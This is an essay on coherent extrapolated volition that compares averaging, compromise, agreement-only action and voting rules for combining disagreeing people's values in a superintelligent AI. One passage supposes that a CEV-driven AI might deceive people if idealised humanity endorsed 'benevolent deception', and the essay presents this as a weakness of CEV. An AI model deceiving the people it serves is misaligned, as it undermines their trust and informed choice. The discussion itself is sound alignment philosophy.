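# How coherent extrapolated volition would combine the values of people who disagree: by averaging or by compromise

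## Coherent extrapolated volition, and what averaging and compromise mean

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, should do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that the AI do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, to the extent that those wants agree.

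Two people could learn every relevant fact, think for a thousand years and still want different futures. Only one future can happen, so an AI that acts for both of them needs a way to combine what they want. It might average their values or look for a compromise that both can accept.

Writers on AI still define their own proposals by contrast with CEV. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human aspirations, accepts replacing what people's choices reveal with some idealised target, but objects that CEV requires somebody to solve the whole problem of extrapolation. That difficulty is serious, but even if extrapolation worked perfectly, the problem of combining people's values would remain.

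### What the proposal is for

Yudkowsky wanted to know what goal to give a superintelligent AI, supposing that programmers had already learned how to give it any goal at all. A short list of good principles would leave too much out, because human psychology has hundreds of drives. An AI that perfectly followed a list of ten principles might keep everyone from harm but take away their liberty. The list might also be wrong. People once regarded slavery as normal, and later generations may be as horrified by some current practice as we are by slavery. In a later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky imagines the ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to aim for glorious deaths in battle.

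His answer is to leave the question to humanity, partly out of fairness. Programmers are "ordinary shmucks", he writes, and deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He also wants to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI, which they would have if its builders wrote their own creed into it.

Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting procedure, not a permanent government. If the AI worked out that humanity would want a different AI, a constitution, or something nobody has thought of, that could replace CEV. The initial rule for combining values may therefore not be final, but Yudkowsky grants that the programmers' choice of starting point could make a huge difference to where things end up. On Arbital, he recommends that a project's first advanced AI do some limited task, and that its builders try CEV only when they are extremely confident that they can give an AI a complicated goal.

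### The definition, clause by clause

"Volition" here means what a person wants in a deeper sense than what they ask for. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. His decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would choose that box if he knew where the diamond was. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. The discussion site LessWrong gives an everyday example of extrapolating someone's volition. A friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade, so you bring the lemonade because you think your friend would want it if they knew what you know.

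Those cases are easy because only one fact is missing. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what code this Fred would want an AI to have. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and he might end up rejecting much of what he now believes. His education could also go in different ways, producing different Freds who would write different AIs.

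Under the 2004 definition of humanity's CEV, the AI should extrapolate what people would wish if they "knew more", as in the case of the diamond, and if they "thought faster". For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks might see and prefer a much simpler way after another week's thought. Yudkowsky extends "thought faster" to include thinking better.

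Next, the AI should consider what people would wish if they "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind would find that he simply hates Steve. It would also find that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that if he hated less, he would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The AI gets this result from Fred's own wish to be better, not from an outside standard of decency, so the clause would not push a person without such a wish towards kindness.

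The AI should also extrapolate what people would want if they had "grown up farther together". Nobody forms their values alone, so it should model how people would argue with and influence one another, as well as how each would think in private.

The remaining clauses cover what the AI should do with the results. It should act "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges", so if humanity's future depends on decisions that people have not yet made and the AI can't predict, it should keep the options open. It should also act "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere", weighing how many people share a wish, how strongly they hold it and how strongly others oppose it. People's wishes should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted". This gives people a say in which of their own desires count, and lets the procedure rewrite itself if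 they would want that.

In Yudkowsky's later, shorter version on Arbital, the AI predicts what people would want if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it does and considered all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly, and had better self-control. It then acts to whatever extent most existing humans would predictably want the same things under those conditions.

### Why people may still disagree

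Yudkowsky gives some reasons to expect disagreement to shrink. Many quarrels rest on factual mistakes or bad reasoning, and others on impulses that people would rather not have. He also thinks that hatreds tend to cancel out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes add up.

An example on Arbital illustrates this sort of agreement. Two scientists disagree about the mass of the electron. One says it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, the other says 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams, and neither would be happy with an AI that believed a figure in between. But they can agree on a method, which is to let the AI weigh the evidence and accept whatever follows. If every moral disagreement were like this one, enough knowledge would resolve it, and nobody would need a rule for combining values.

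But Yudkowsky doesn't think every moral disagreement is like this one. He considers it unlikely that all humans are ultimately asking the same moral question. In 2004 he described a case in which only 20% of people would care about niceness after extrapolation. The other 80% might vote to let anyone with a computer create innocent sentient beings and torture them, or to disenfranchise the 20%. He called this a real possibility but declined to write in a safeguard against it, because he thought programmers who fix the outcome in advance have taken over the world.

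*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the research group Forethought, goes further and argues that reflection may make people's values diverge. It grants that much moral disagreement is really disagreement about facts. Two people may differ over legal euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. It also grants that people with very different worldviews agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy. Its concern is that these things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement tells us little about what people want them for. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter will both favour curing diseases. Given vastly more power, the first may aim at a life of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second could regard as a poor life.

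People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views might diverge with more of it. Forethought points out that two walkers who leave the same spot are still close together after ten metres in any direction, but it would be rash to infer that they will be close after a hundred miles. Even two people who both ended up as classical utilitarians, who aim only to maximise wellbeing, could disagree about which experiences are best. And there may be no neutral way to reflect, because each person has to decide how much to trust their first intuitions and how far to let an argument move them from their present views.

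This argument is plausible, but Forethought is asking whether people would converge on a future close to the best possible one, which is more than CEV requires. People who disagree about the best possible experience can still agree that they don't want an AI to kill them. The argument suggests that extrapolated humanity wouldn't agree on everything, quite possibly including the largest choices about the far future, but it doesn't show that they would agree on nothing. This can't be checked because nobody can carry out the extrapolation.

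How much disagreement remains also depends on how much the AI idealises people's values. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, complained that CEV doesn't let people resolve their inconsistencies for themselves. In 2010 he proposed an alternative, Coherent Aggregated Volition. According to a summary on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, it leaves that process to people, even if more of humanity's bad side survives as a result. An AI that worked this way would presumably have more conflict to deal with.

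### Why the AI needs a rule

Giving every person their own wish, an option Yudkowsky considered, would not avoid the problem. Somebody would still have to decide who counts as an individual and what happens when two individuals' wishes conflict. If the programmers built those decisions into a system of purely individual wishes, humanity would have no collective way to correct them later.

Sometimes the AI can stay out of a disagreement. Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that if people agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the first and not interfere with the second. This works for toppings because each person can eat their own pizza. But many people care about the world beyond their own lives. Suppose one person wants no animal anywhere to suffer and another wants to go on hunting. If the AI could stop the hunt but stays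 out, it sides with the hunter. A reader commenting on the Arbital article makes the related point that abundance might end conflict among people who only want happy, normal lives, but people with preferences about the world at large will still compete for resources.

People can also disagree about whose values should count, and by how much. One person might give equal weight to everyone now alive, another might weight people by their current influence, and a third might include everyone who has ever lived. Yudkowsky starts with everyone now alive, weighted equally.

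He gives a small example of a rule for combining wishes. Two people ask for juice, and you can bring only one kind. If there is a kind they both like, you should bring that. If there isn't, he suggests finding one that one of them likes and the other is "meh" about, and flipping a coin or something similar to decide who wins. The rule is sensible for juice, but it is a substantive rule that puts agreement first and leaves the rest partly to chance, and someone could reasonably have proposed another.

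Developers of language models face the same choice on a smaller scale when they train one model on many people's preferences. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of that work, lists equal weighting, consensus, helping whoever is worst off and choosing at random among the options, and notes that these methods "encode different normative priorities". Even a developer who knows accurately what everyone wants still has to choose among these methods.

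### Utility, averaging and compromise

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by one person's own values, not a measure of pleasure. Someone who cares about strangers can assign high utility to a world in which strangers flourish after her death. CEV uses the values a person would hold after extrapolation.

Averaging means adding up everyone's utility for an outcome, dividing by the number of people, and choosing the outcome for which the result is highest. If *u*ᵢ(*x*) is person *i*'s utility for outcome *x*, and there are *n* people, the AI picks the *x* that makes

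(*u*₁(*x*) + *u*₂(*x*) + … + *u*ₙ(*x*)) / *n*

as large as possible. Anyone who thinks that some people should count for more can multiply each person's utility by a weight before adding.

Averaging applies to the utilities, not to the outcomes, so it need not produce a middle outcome like the electron mass that neither scientist wanted. It can pick exactly what one group wanted and another dreaded, as long as the first group gains enough.

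The philosopher Wendt defines a compromise as an arrangement that two or more parties agree to but regard as second-best. It need not result from bargaining or reflect who has the most power. Under CEV, the AI would choose for billions of people who never met to reach an agreement. Adapted to CEV, then, a compromise is an outcome that the AI chooses because it is acceptable to the parties, even if another outcome has a higher average.

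The AI might take an acceptable outcome to be one that satisfies the most people or one that dissatisfies the fewest. These can differ because people are often neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. Suppose ten friends can order only one pizza. Seven love anchovies and three can't stand them, while all ten are indifferent to plain cheese. Satisfying the most people favours anchovies, which seven would love, while dissatisfying the fewest favours cheese, which nobody minds. When people speak of a compromise, they usually mean something like the cheese. Both aims only count people, though, so they treat someone who is mildly annoyed the same as someone who is horrified.

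### Ten people and four outcomes

To compare the possible rules, suppose ten people are still divided into three groups after extrapolation: X with five people, Y with three and Z with two. The AI can bring about one of four outcomes, and members of the same group assign the same utility to any given outcome.

| Outcome | X (5 people) | Y (3 people) | Z (2 people) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
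| A | 100 | 60 | 0 | 68 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 20 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 40 | 56 |
| D | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

We assume for now that the numbers are comparable, so that 60 for someone in X is just as good as 60 for someone in Z. This is a large assumption that will need questioning later.

Outcome A has the highest average, since (5 × 100 + 3 × 60 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 68. It also leaves both members of Z with nothing. Outcome C averages only 56, but it leaves nobody at 30 or below. (Neither does D, at a lower average still.) If the AI moves from A to C, each person in X loses 40 points, each person in Z gains 40, and Y is unaffected. There are more people in X than in Z, so the average falls. Whether the AI should make the move anyway is a small version of the whole dispute, on which there are four main views:

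1. The AI should act only where people agree and leave other matters open, or, in a remark of Yudkowsky's that Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes, it "should only act on the coherent parts".
2. The AI should choose the outcome with the highest average utility, a view that draws on the economist John Harsanyi's proof of 1955, which *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) credits with showing that a society which is rational and respects unanimous preferences must add up its members' utilities.
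3. The AI should choose the outcome that leaves people least dissatisfied, even if another outcome has a higher average.
4. The AI should choose what the parties would settle on in a fair bargain, where, as in the "classic compromise" of *Valuing Compromise for the Common Good*, every side gives something up and still does better by its own lights than it would have done without a deal.

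## The view that it acts only where people agree

Yudkowsky himself thinks the AI should mostly leave disagreements unresolved. Such an AI only has to find out what people agree on, whereas one that averaged people's utilities would have to rank every possible future from best to worst.

But billions of people will almost never all agree, so the AI still needs rules for how much agreement is enough, and the 2004 essay gives some.

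### How much agreement is enough

The rules start with individuals, because one person's volition can be unclear on its own. Yudkowsky calls it "spread" when the AI can't predict what you would want, as when it can work out only that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. He calls it "muddle" when your wants contradict themselves, as when you wouldn't want a banana if you got one but would complain indignantly if you didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain your volition to you as you are now. You would readily agree with a short-distance volition once you heard it. You would accept a medium-distance one only after long education and argument, but it would then seem obvious. A long-distance one would baffle you. Yudkowsky described these measures as ad hoc and expected to replace them.

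The AI could still help someone whose preferences are in a muddle. On Arbital, Yudkowsky considers a person who prefers onions to pineapple on their pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No set of utilities fits those choices, since onions would have to score higher than themselves. The AI could still bring whichever topping the person picks when offered all three, or let them choose and only make sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

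Coherence is strong agreement among many people whose volitions on the question are neither muddled nor spread, with no strong disagreement against it. It increases as more people actively agree, and as they hold the wish with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. Each additional person who actively disagrees reduces it, but less so if their opposition is muddled.

In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky writes that a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%, so this is not a majority vote. Suppose 60% of people would vaguely like the AI to abolish winter, though many of them would also miss the snow. Another 10% have built their lives around the cold and are sure they want to keep it, and the rest don't care. A head count favours abolishing winter by six to one, but under Yudkowsky's rules the AI might well keep winter. We can't be more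 certain than that, because he doesn't say how many weak wishes add up to a strong one, or how the AI would compare the strength of different people's wishes.

### Why a "no" needs fewer people than a "yes"

Yudkowsky wants it to be easier to counter coherence than to create it. The more of the future an action would close off, the more agreement the AI needs before taking it. Stopping somebody from releasing a lethal virus rules out only a narrow slice of possible futures, so a fairly small consensus is enough. Moving everyone into cities of one particular design would rule out nearly all other futures, so the AI would need a very large consensus.

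Yudkowsky's rule is more careful than one that simply makes it easy for the AI to prevent things and hard for it to act. An AI that prevented every way of life except farming would in effect steer everyone onto farms. Because his rule depends on the size of the slice of possible futures the AI steers people into, nobody could get around it by calling this prevention.

Positive wishes also lose weight faster than warnings as the extrapolation gets longer or less certain. Yudkowsky supposes there is an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for no reason we could understand. He doesn't think this would justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake now, but it probably would justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the prediction turned out to be wrong, keeping the cheesecakes would have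 wasted some storage space, while encouraging people to fill their lives with them could have made many lives worse.

When there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should put the problem aside and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down in an orderly way, rather than guess. People often asked Yudkowsky how CEV forces individual volitions to cohere. He replied that "the dynamic", his word for the procedure, "doesn't force anything". Perhaps humanity wants nothing in the relevant sense. If so, that is the correct answer, and an AI that produced a different one would no longer be doing what people want.

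On Arbital, he is more worried about disagreement. The AI can ignore a disagreement about pizza toppings, but if it found that people wouldn't even agree on not being turned into paperclips, he would suspect that the programmers had picked a silly definition of what people want and tell them to rethink it.

### Averaging or avoiding dissatisfaction

Some of these passages sound like averaging, because the strength of people's preferences counts as well as their number, as it does in a sum of utilities. If 60 people would each gain one point from losing winter and 10 would each lose eight, the total would fall by 20, so an AI that averaged would also keep winter. On Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that vegans needn't seize control of CEV to protect animals. Most people would not get huge amounts of utility from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide for them, so even a small group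 that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. Averaging would support the same argument, since the minority wins by having more at stake. Yudkowsky also grants that a majority with enough to gain could override the minority.

In 2004 Yudkowsky also wrote that the AI would look for a solution suited to the "statistical aggregate" of humankind. In context, the phrase is about prediction, although on its own it suggests that the AI adds everyone up. The AI might be unable to foresee what any particular person would decide, but be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition, and that might be enough to act on. The sentence is also about satisficing, which means choosing something good enough instead of searching for the best. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want the AI to satisfice by giving civilisation "emergency first aid" rather than deciding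 its future. Averaging in the usual sense, by contrast, requires the AI to maximise.

The juice example points more clearly away from averaging. When no juice pleased both people, Yudkowsky looked for one that one of them liked and the other didn't mind. Suppose Ann would get 10 points from orange juice and 3 from apple, while Ben would lose 2 from orange and is indifferent to apple. Averaging favours orange, which has the higher total, 8 against 3. Yudkowsky's advice rules out orange because Ben dislikes it, and favours apple because he doesn't mind it. If there is also a juice that Ben likes and Ann doesn't mind, Yudkowsky's advice is to flip a coin between that and apple.

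The remark about juice is weak evidence, but the 2004 rules support the same reading because they make it easier to counter coherence than to create it. In the example of the ten people in groups X, Y and Z, outcome A has the highest average but gives nothing to the two members of Z, who are a fifth of the population and presumably object strongly. X's five members want A just as strongly, so this case is harder than one with a muddled majority. Still, given the asymmetry in the rules, the AI probably shouldn't bring about A. That doesn't mean it should bring about C, which leaves nobody badly off but is only the third choice of half the people. The rules plausibly exclude A but don't choose among the other outcomes.

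Yudkowsky's view is closer to avoiding dissatisfaction than to averaging, but it isn't quite either. In his view, enough strong support can outweigh an objection, so a dissatisfied person has no veto. An AI that aimed to leave people least dissatisfied would also still pick an outcome, whereas Yudkowsky's AI may stop without picking one.

### When the AI stands back

Inaction also has consequences. Suppose that if the AI does nothing, both members of Z get 90 and everyone in X and Y gets 20. The average is then 34, lower than for any of the four outcomes the AI could bring about. But each member of Z would lose at least 45 points under any of the four, so they object to all of them. If the AI therefore does nothing, Z gets its way only because it prefers what happens without the AI, and the other eight people stay at 20, although outcome D would have left nobody below 45. Someone who cares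 about the average and someone who cares about the worst-off would both think the AI had made a mistake.

X and Y can also say "no", because they strongly object to the future they will get if the AI does nothing. Every available course, including doing nothing, then meets a strong objection, and an AI that has learned only to listen for objections can't tell which to heed. To decide, it has to compare the objections by their strength, their number or in some other way, which is the problem that acting only on agreement was supposed to avoid.

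Yudkowsky could reply that when the AI stands back, people can go on arguing, voting and trading, and may settle the question better than an AI would. This is a good reply when they have fair ways to settle it and time to use them, but it is weaker when the people who benefit from the AI's inaction also control the courts and the armies.

Waiting for people to agree can also do harm. Suppose some people want to wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria, and others want to preserve every species. Yudkowsky says the AI should leave options open where people's future decisions are unpredictable. Because extinction is hard to undo, the AI would keep the mosquitoes for now, and people would go on dying of malaria in the meantime.

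A superintelligence might satisfy both sides by curing malaria and leaving the mosquitoes alone. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, illustrates the general point with two people who each want an apple. They have no conflict if there are two apples, but may be unable to avoid conflict if there is only one. On his reading, an AI aligned with human values needs to reach outcomes that satisfy everyone, given the resources it has, but need not make people agree about everything. This could shrink the problem a great deal, since a superintelligence would have a lot of resources, but it wouldn't help with people who object to the mosquitoes' existence in itself.

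### How far people would converge

How the AI handles disagreement matters less if people disagree less. Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to remove much of the disagreement, as people correct their mistakes and their hatreds cancel out. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, suspects that extrapolation would increase it.

In *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, Armstrong imagines a fundamentalist Christian, a strong Marxist, an extreme libertarian and a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. We can infer very little from their ideologies about their everyday conduct, such as whether they are rude or compassionate. We can infer more about how they vote and which charities they support, and ideology would be the best guide to what each would do with the power to redesign the universe. Armstrong thinks that the paradise of one would nearly always be hell for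 the others. People differ much less in what he calls "near mode", where they deal with concrete daily matters, than in "far mode", where they think about distant ideals. CEV is based on what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were, and he thinks this would depend mostly on their far-mode ideals. Coherence would therefore be harder to reach as the AI extrapolated further.

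One commenter replied that the extrapolation would mostly remove far mode, the abstract way people think about distant things. The AI would work out what a Christian fundamentalist would choose if they expected the same concrete results from each action as the AI does, rather than tell them that God doesn't exist and model their angry reaction. This is a fair reply, since many people who like a grand plan on paper would hate to live in it. But the same commenter was unsure how to balance a person's verbal decisions against their urges. The answer could affect how much disagreement survives, because the Marxist and the libertarian stay far apart if stated principles take priority.

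Another commenter pointed out that society quickly makes people behave alike but makes them share values only slowly, if at all. Two neighbours may both be polite because others would punish rudeness. If so, people agree less than Armstrong supposes, even in near mode, and an AI that freed them from social pressure might discover that they disagree.

Armstrong would rather construct humanity's coherent volition first and extrapolate it afterwards. This would start from people as they are now, when they have more in common than they would after extrapolation. But the AI would need a rule for combining their present wants, so it would face the aggregation problem sooner. It would also combine those wants before correcting the mistakes in them. If most people accepted slavery out of ignorance, the combined volition would include that acceptance, and extrapolation might not remove it.

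Yudkowsky suggested a different adjustment in 2004. If one plausible definition of what humanity wants yields no agreement, the AI could try a few others. For example, it could extrapolate far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to cohere, unless their long-distance selves objected. So he expects further extrapolation to help, at least up to a point, whereas Armstrong expects it to hurt. He says the AI should consider few alternatives, accept one that is good enough, and never force an agreement that isn't there. A human he calls the Last Judge would check that the answer made sense. These limits matter because redefining what people want until they agree could produce a definition that has little to do with what they want. He warns on Arbital that if a project needed a dozen attempts, the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

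A more basic objection is that CEV misunderstands why people disagree. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, take CEV to imply that all moral disagreements come from misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our best selves would reject. They think societies work despite deep disagreements that argument can't resolve, because norms, courts and legislatures keep the peace. Following the philosopher Michael Walzer, they deny that people hold a shared core morality with local customs added on top. In their view, each person has the whole morality of their own culture, and breaking its most local rules feels just as serious as breaking the ones everyone shares. A morality that pleased everyone would have to be very thin, if one could exist at all.

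In a later paper, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up with the same values. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace with another and still get a consistent geometry. They also cite research that they say shows some disagreements persist however much education, information and time to think people have.

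That evidence counts for something, but it comes from people whose education left them knowing far less than a superintelligence would. In one of the paper's examples, Christians believe in an indivisible soul and Buddhists deny that there is one. If there is a fact of the matter, an AI that knew it would extrapolate both groups to the same belief. The paper's example of fairness is harder to dismiss. Some cultures think fair shares are equal, while others think shares should depend on need, effort or rank. Two people could know every fact about a harvest and who worked on it, and still disagree about how to divide it.

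Leibo and colleagues are less convincing about what Yudkowsky assumes. In his 2004 essay, he imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are about to build a superintelligence and ask themselves what advice they would give to an atheist in their position. The two sides agree only on a procedure, which is to extrapolate everybody, but Leibo and colleagues read the story as one in which they discover that they share a single extrapolated volition. The programmers accept this procedure while still hoping that everyone will come to see the light of Islam, and Yudkowsky would rather they kept that hope, so that they aren't tempted to meddle. He also allows that humanity may want nothing coherent.

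If the critics are right, CEV is still coherent, but the AI may not have much to do. The 2024 paper notes that even the aim of stopping AI from killing everyone is controversial, because people who would rather spend the money on caring for the sick resent paying for somebody else's priority. But this dispute is about how to spend scarce resources today. The people who would rather fund hospitals don't want an AI to kill them either, and a superintelligence that already existed could presumably refrain from killing people without taking much money from hospitals.

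*Position* offers its own thin list as an alternative to CEV. An AI should be accurate, honest, competent and bound by predictable rules, because people need these things to succeed at almost any goal. Beyond these requirements, it should defer to a plurality of values. The requirements apply regardless of what people would want on reflection. If an AI running CEV concluded that idealised humanity would endorse some benevolent deception, it would deceive people, whereas an AI bound by these requirements would not. The proposal is less open than CEV, but developers can partly check today whether an AI meets its standards. The requirements mainly concern means, so two people who both need an honest AI may still want it to help them build incompatible worlds.

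A commenter replying to Armstrong suggests that people with different values could converge by compromising on a joint set of goals instead of trying to conquer one another. Historical trends towards cooperation would then count in CEV's favour. This may well be the most likely way for extrapolated people to reach an agreement, but they would be agreeing on a deal while still wanting different things. Its terms would depend on how they bargained and on what each could expect without it.

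### Letting extrapolated people choose the rule

If people would disagree about outcomes, perhaps they could still agree on how to settle their disagreements. CEV allows for this, since extrapolated humanity could replace CEV's starting rules. People could then consider averaging, compromise and other methods themselves, and the programmers wouldn't have to choose.

People may also disagree about the rule for combining their values. Those who would do well under averaging may prefer it, while those who would do badly may prefer another rule. The AI then needs a second rule to combine their opinions about rules. If people disagree about that one too, it needs a third to choose the second, and so on without end. Somebody has to stop the regress by picking a starting rule. Yudkowsky accepts this, and writes that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum".

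Yudkowsky has no settled view about what the starting rule should be, and he had second thoughts about his rules on coherence in the same essay that set them out. If doing anything takes very wide agreement, so does changing the rules, and humanity could get stuck with whatever the programmers first thought of. He suggested that a sufficiently strong win should perhaps let people rewrite the whole procedure without "striking something resembling a political compromise". He would like to live in a world that required compromise over rules but not over meta-rules, the rules for making rules, because once compromise is compulsory at that level, anyone who wants to abolish it has to compromise on how to abolish it.

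So Yudkowsky demoted the rules on coherence and influence. They might be features of a good place to live, and might appear in the starting procedure only if they didn't make that procedure too hard to change. The minority whose strong "no" was supposed to stop an action is protected only as long as the rules last, and a large enough majority could change them. In several places Yudkowsky assumes that a majority would decide such things. He writes that settling how to judge wisdom would take a majority vote of extrapolated volitions, and he would let a majority choose whether to include chimpanzees in the next round.

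A rule that endorses itself might offer an escape from the regress. People would use it to choose among outcomes, then use it again to choose among rules, and it would select itself. Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, calls such a rule self-selective. Each person ranks the rival rules by the outcomes they would produce. *Self-selective social choice functions*, a later paper, counts the rule in use as inconsistent if it then picks a rival.

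Ordinary voting can fail this test. Suppose nine people have three possible outcomes, P, Q and R:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | P | Q | R |
| 3 | Q | R | P |
| 2 | R | Q | P |

If the outcome with the most first choices wins, they get P. A rival rule gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. P then has 8 points, Q has 12 and R has 7, so they get Q. If the nine vote on which rule to use, the four who prefer P to Q vote for the existing rule and the other five vote for the rival. The existing rule therefore requires them to switch to the rival, which has the most first choices.

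Koray proved that this problem is nearly universal. He considered rules that use only people's rankings and are both unanimous, so that an outcome everyone puts first wins, and neutral, so that no outcome is favoured because of its name. With three or more outcomes, the only such rules that select themselves under any rankings and against any rival rules are dictatorships, in which one person's first choice always wins. A dictatorship selects itself because the dictator ranks rules by their results, and no other rule gives the dictator better results.

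This doesn't show that CEV would fail, because Yudkowsky's rules don't meet the conditions. They take account of how strongly people want things, while Koray's use only rankings. They also aren't neutral if they make it harder to steer the world than to leave it alone. And the AI only needs a rule that the actual human population would endorse after extrapolation, not one that every imaginable population would endorse. *Self-selective social choice functions* tries to avoid the problem by having a constitution exclude inefficient rules first, so that the rule in use has fewer alternatives to beat, but somebody still has to choose the constitution.

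If the AI can compare people's utilities, the difficulty is nearly the reverse, because too many rules would lead the AI to keep them. Two examples are averaging and maximin, the rule that chooses the outcome whose worst-off person has the highest utility. Among the original four outcomes for groups X, Y and Z, averaging picks A and maximin picks D. Suppose people care about rules only for their results. An AI that started with averaging would keep it, because average utility is 68 under A and 45 under D. An AI that started with maximin would keep that rule instead, because the worst-off person has a utility of 0 under A and 45 under D. Checking whether the AI would keep its starting rule therefore can't help us choose between the two. A majority vote would favour averaging by eight to two, since everyone in X and Y prefers A to D. If changing the rule required unanimity, the AI would keep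 whichever rule it started with.

Some economists have found more encouraging results for majority voting. Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson (2004) studied people who face a series of yes-or-no decisions and don't know in advance which side they will be on. Each person judges a voting rule by how often they expect to get their way. The rules range from simple majority to unanimity and are anonymous, meaning it doesn't matter who casts which vote. According to Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, Barberà and Jackson found that if people must use the same rule for ordinary decisions and for changing the rule, simple majority is the only stable one.

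Suppose each of five people is equally likely to be for or against any proposal, independently of the others. If a proposal needs all five votes to pass, each person gets their way about 53% of the time. Under simple majority, each gets their way about 69% of the time, so all five would vote to switch to majority rule.

These people treat losing a proposal they wanted as no worse than having one forced on them. Yudkowsky's reason for listening to "no" is that having a proposal forced on you is often worse, and people who agreed with him might keep a more demanding rule than majority voting. Extrapolated people might also have a good idea which side of the big questions they were on, and those who expected to be in a permanent minority would have no reason to like majority voting.

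The result also depends on anonymity. If the five may adopt a rule that treats them differently, three of them can vote to exclude the other two and decide by majority among themselves. The three then get their way 75% of the time, up from 69%, and the other two fall to 50%, no better than chance. Gafni proves that when voters are equally likely to be on either side, and those who don't care about a change of rule might vote for it, only dictatorship is stable. The theorem covers all rules under which a unanimous vote prevails and extra support never defeats a proposal. In an extension where voters look further ahead, a coalition may decline a change that would benefit it if it expects a second change to leave it worse off. Extrapolated people would presumably look ahead in this way, and some would presumably refuse to exclude anyone because it was unfair, a consideration Gafni's model leaves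 out. CEV starts by counting everyone equally, but people may rewrite it, so the procedure itself doesn't guarantee that it will continue to do so.

Yudkowsky foresaw that different starting rules might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard. He suggested that a CEV could survey them to see whether one obviously stood out. If none did, he was content with any of them, as long as people ended up in "a Nice Place to Live". That is reasonable if all the endpoints are good for everyone. But the members of Z get 45 if the AI starts with maximin and nothing if it starts with averaging, so the programmers' choice of starting rule would matter a great deal to them.

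## The view that it should average

An AI that averaged people's utilities would bring about outcome A and leave both members of Z with nothing, so anyone who wants it to average needs a good argument. The best one is a theorem Harsanyi published in 1955 about averaging people's evaluations of outcomes, which is easy to confuse with averaging their answers.

### Averaging people's answers

In an example from Arbital, one scientist correctly puts the electron's mass at 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and another puts it at 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Both reject a compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ grams, which is halfway between their answers only on a logarithmic scale. The ordinary mean is about 4.55 × 10⁻²⁸ grams. Both compromises are wrong, and someone has to choose a scale even to calculate one.

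An AI that averaged the scientists' evaluations would look at how good each scientist thought it would be for the AI to believe each figure. Both would presumably think it bad for the AI to believe something false, and both think the middle figure is false, so that figure would score badly. Likewise, if half a country wants everyone to drive on the left and the other half wants everyone to drive on the right, averaging their answers would send traffic down the middle of the road, but averaging their evaluations would pick a side, because everyone thinks either side is better than the middle.

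Goertzel's alternative to CEV, *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), is closer to averaging answers. He takes each person's goals and beliefs together, because what a goal means usually depends on what the person believes. The AI then looks for one set of goals and beliefs that does well on four criteria: logical consistency, compactness, evidence for its beliefs, and average similarity to the sets that people actually hold.

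The evidence criterion should stop the AI from choosing a mass that neither scientist believes. But evidence can't settle whether liberty matters more than equality, so on such questions the AI would have to rely mostly on similarity, and the result would depend on how it measured that. Suppose two people want a speed limit of 50 and a third wants 110. The AI would choose 50 if it minimized the average distance from what they want, but 70 if it minimized the average squared distance. Goertzel doesn't specify which measure to use, how to measure compactness, consistency and evidence, or how to weigh the four criteria against one another. He considers these free parameters a feature and suspects that CEV would have them too if anyone spelled it out as precisely. He may be right about CEV, but he also expects different groups to argue for different parameters, so they would still need a way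 to resolve that disagreement.

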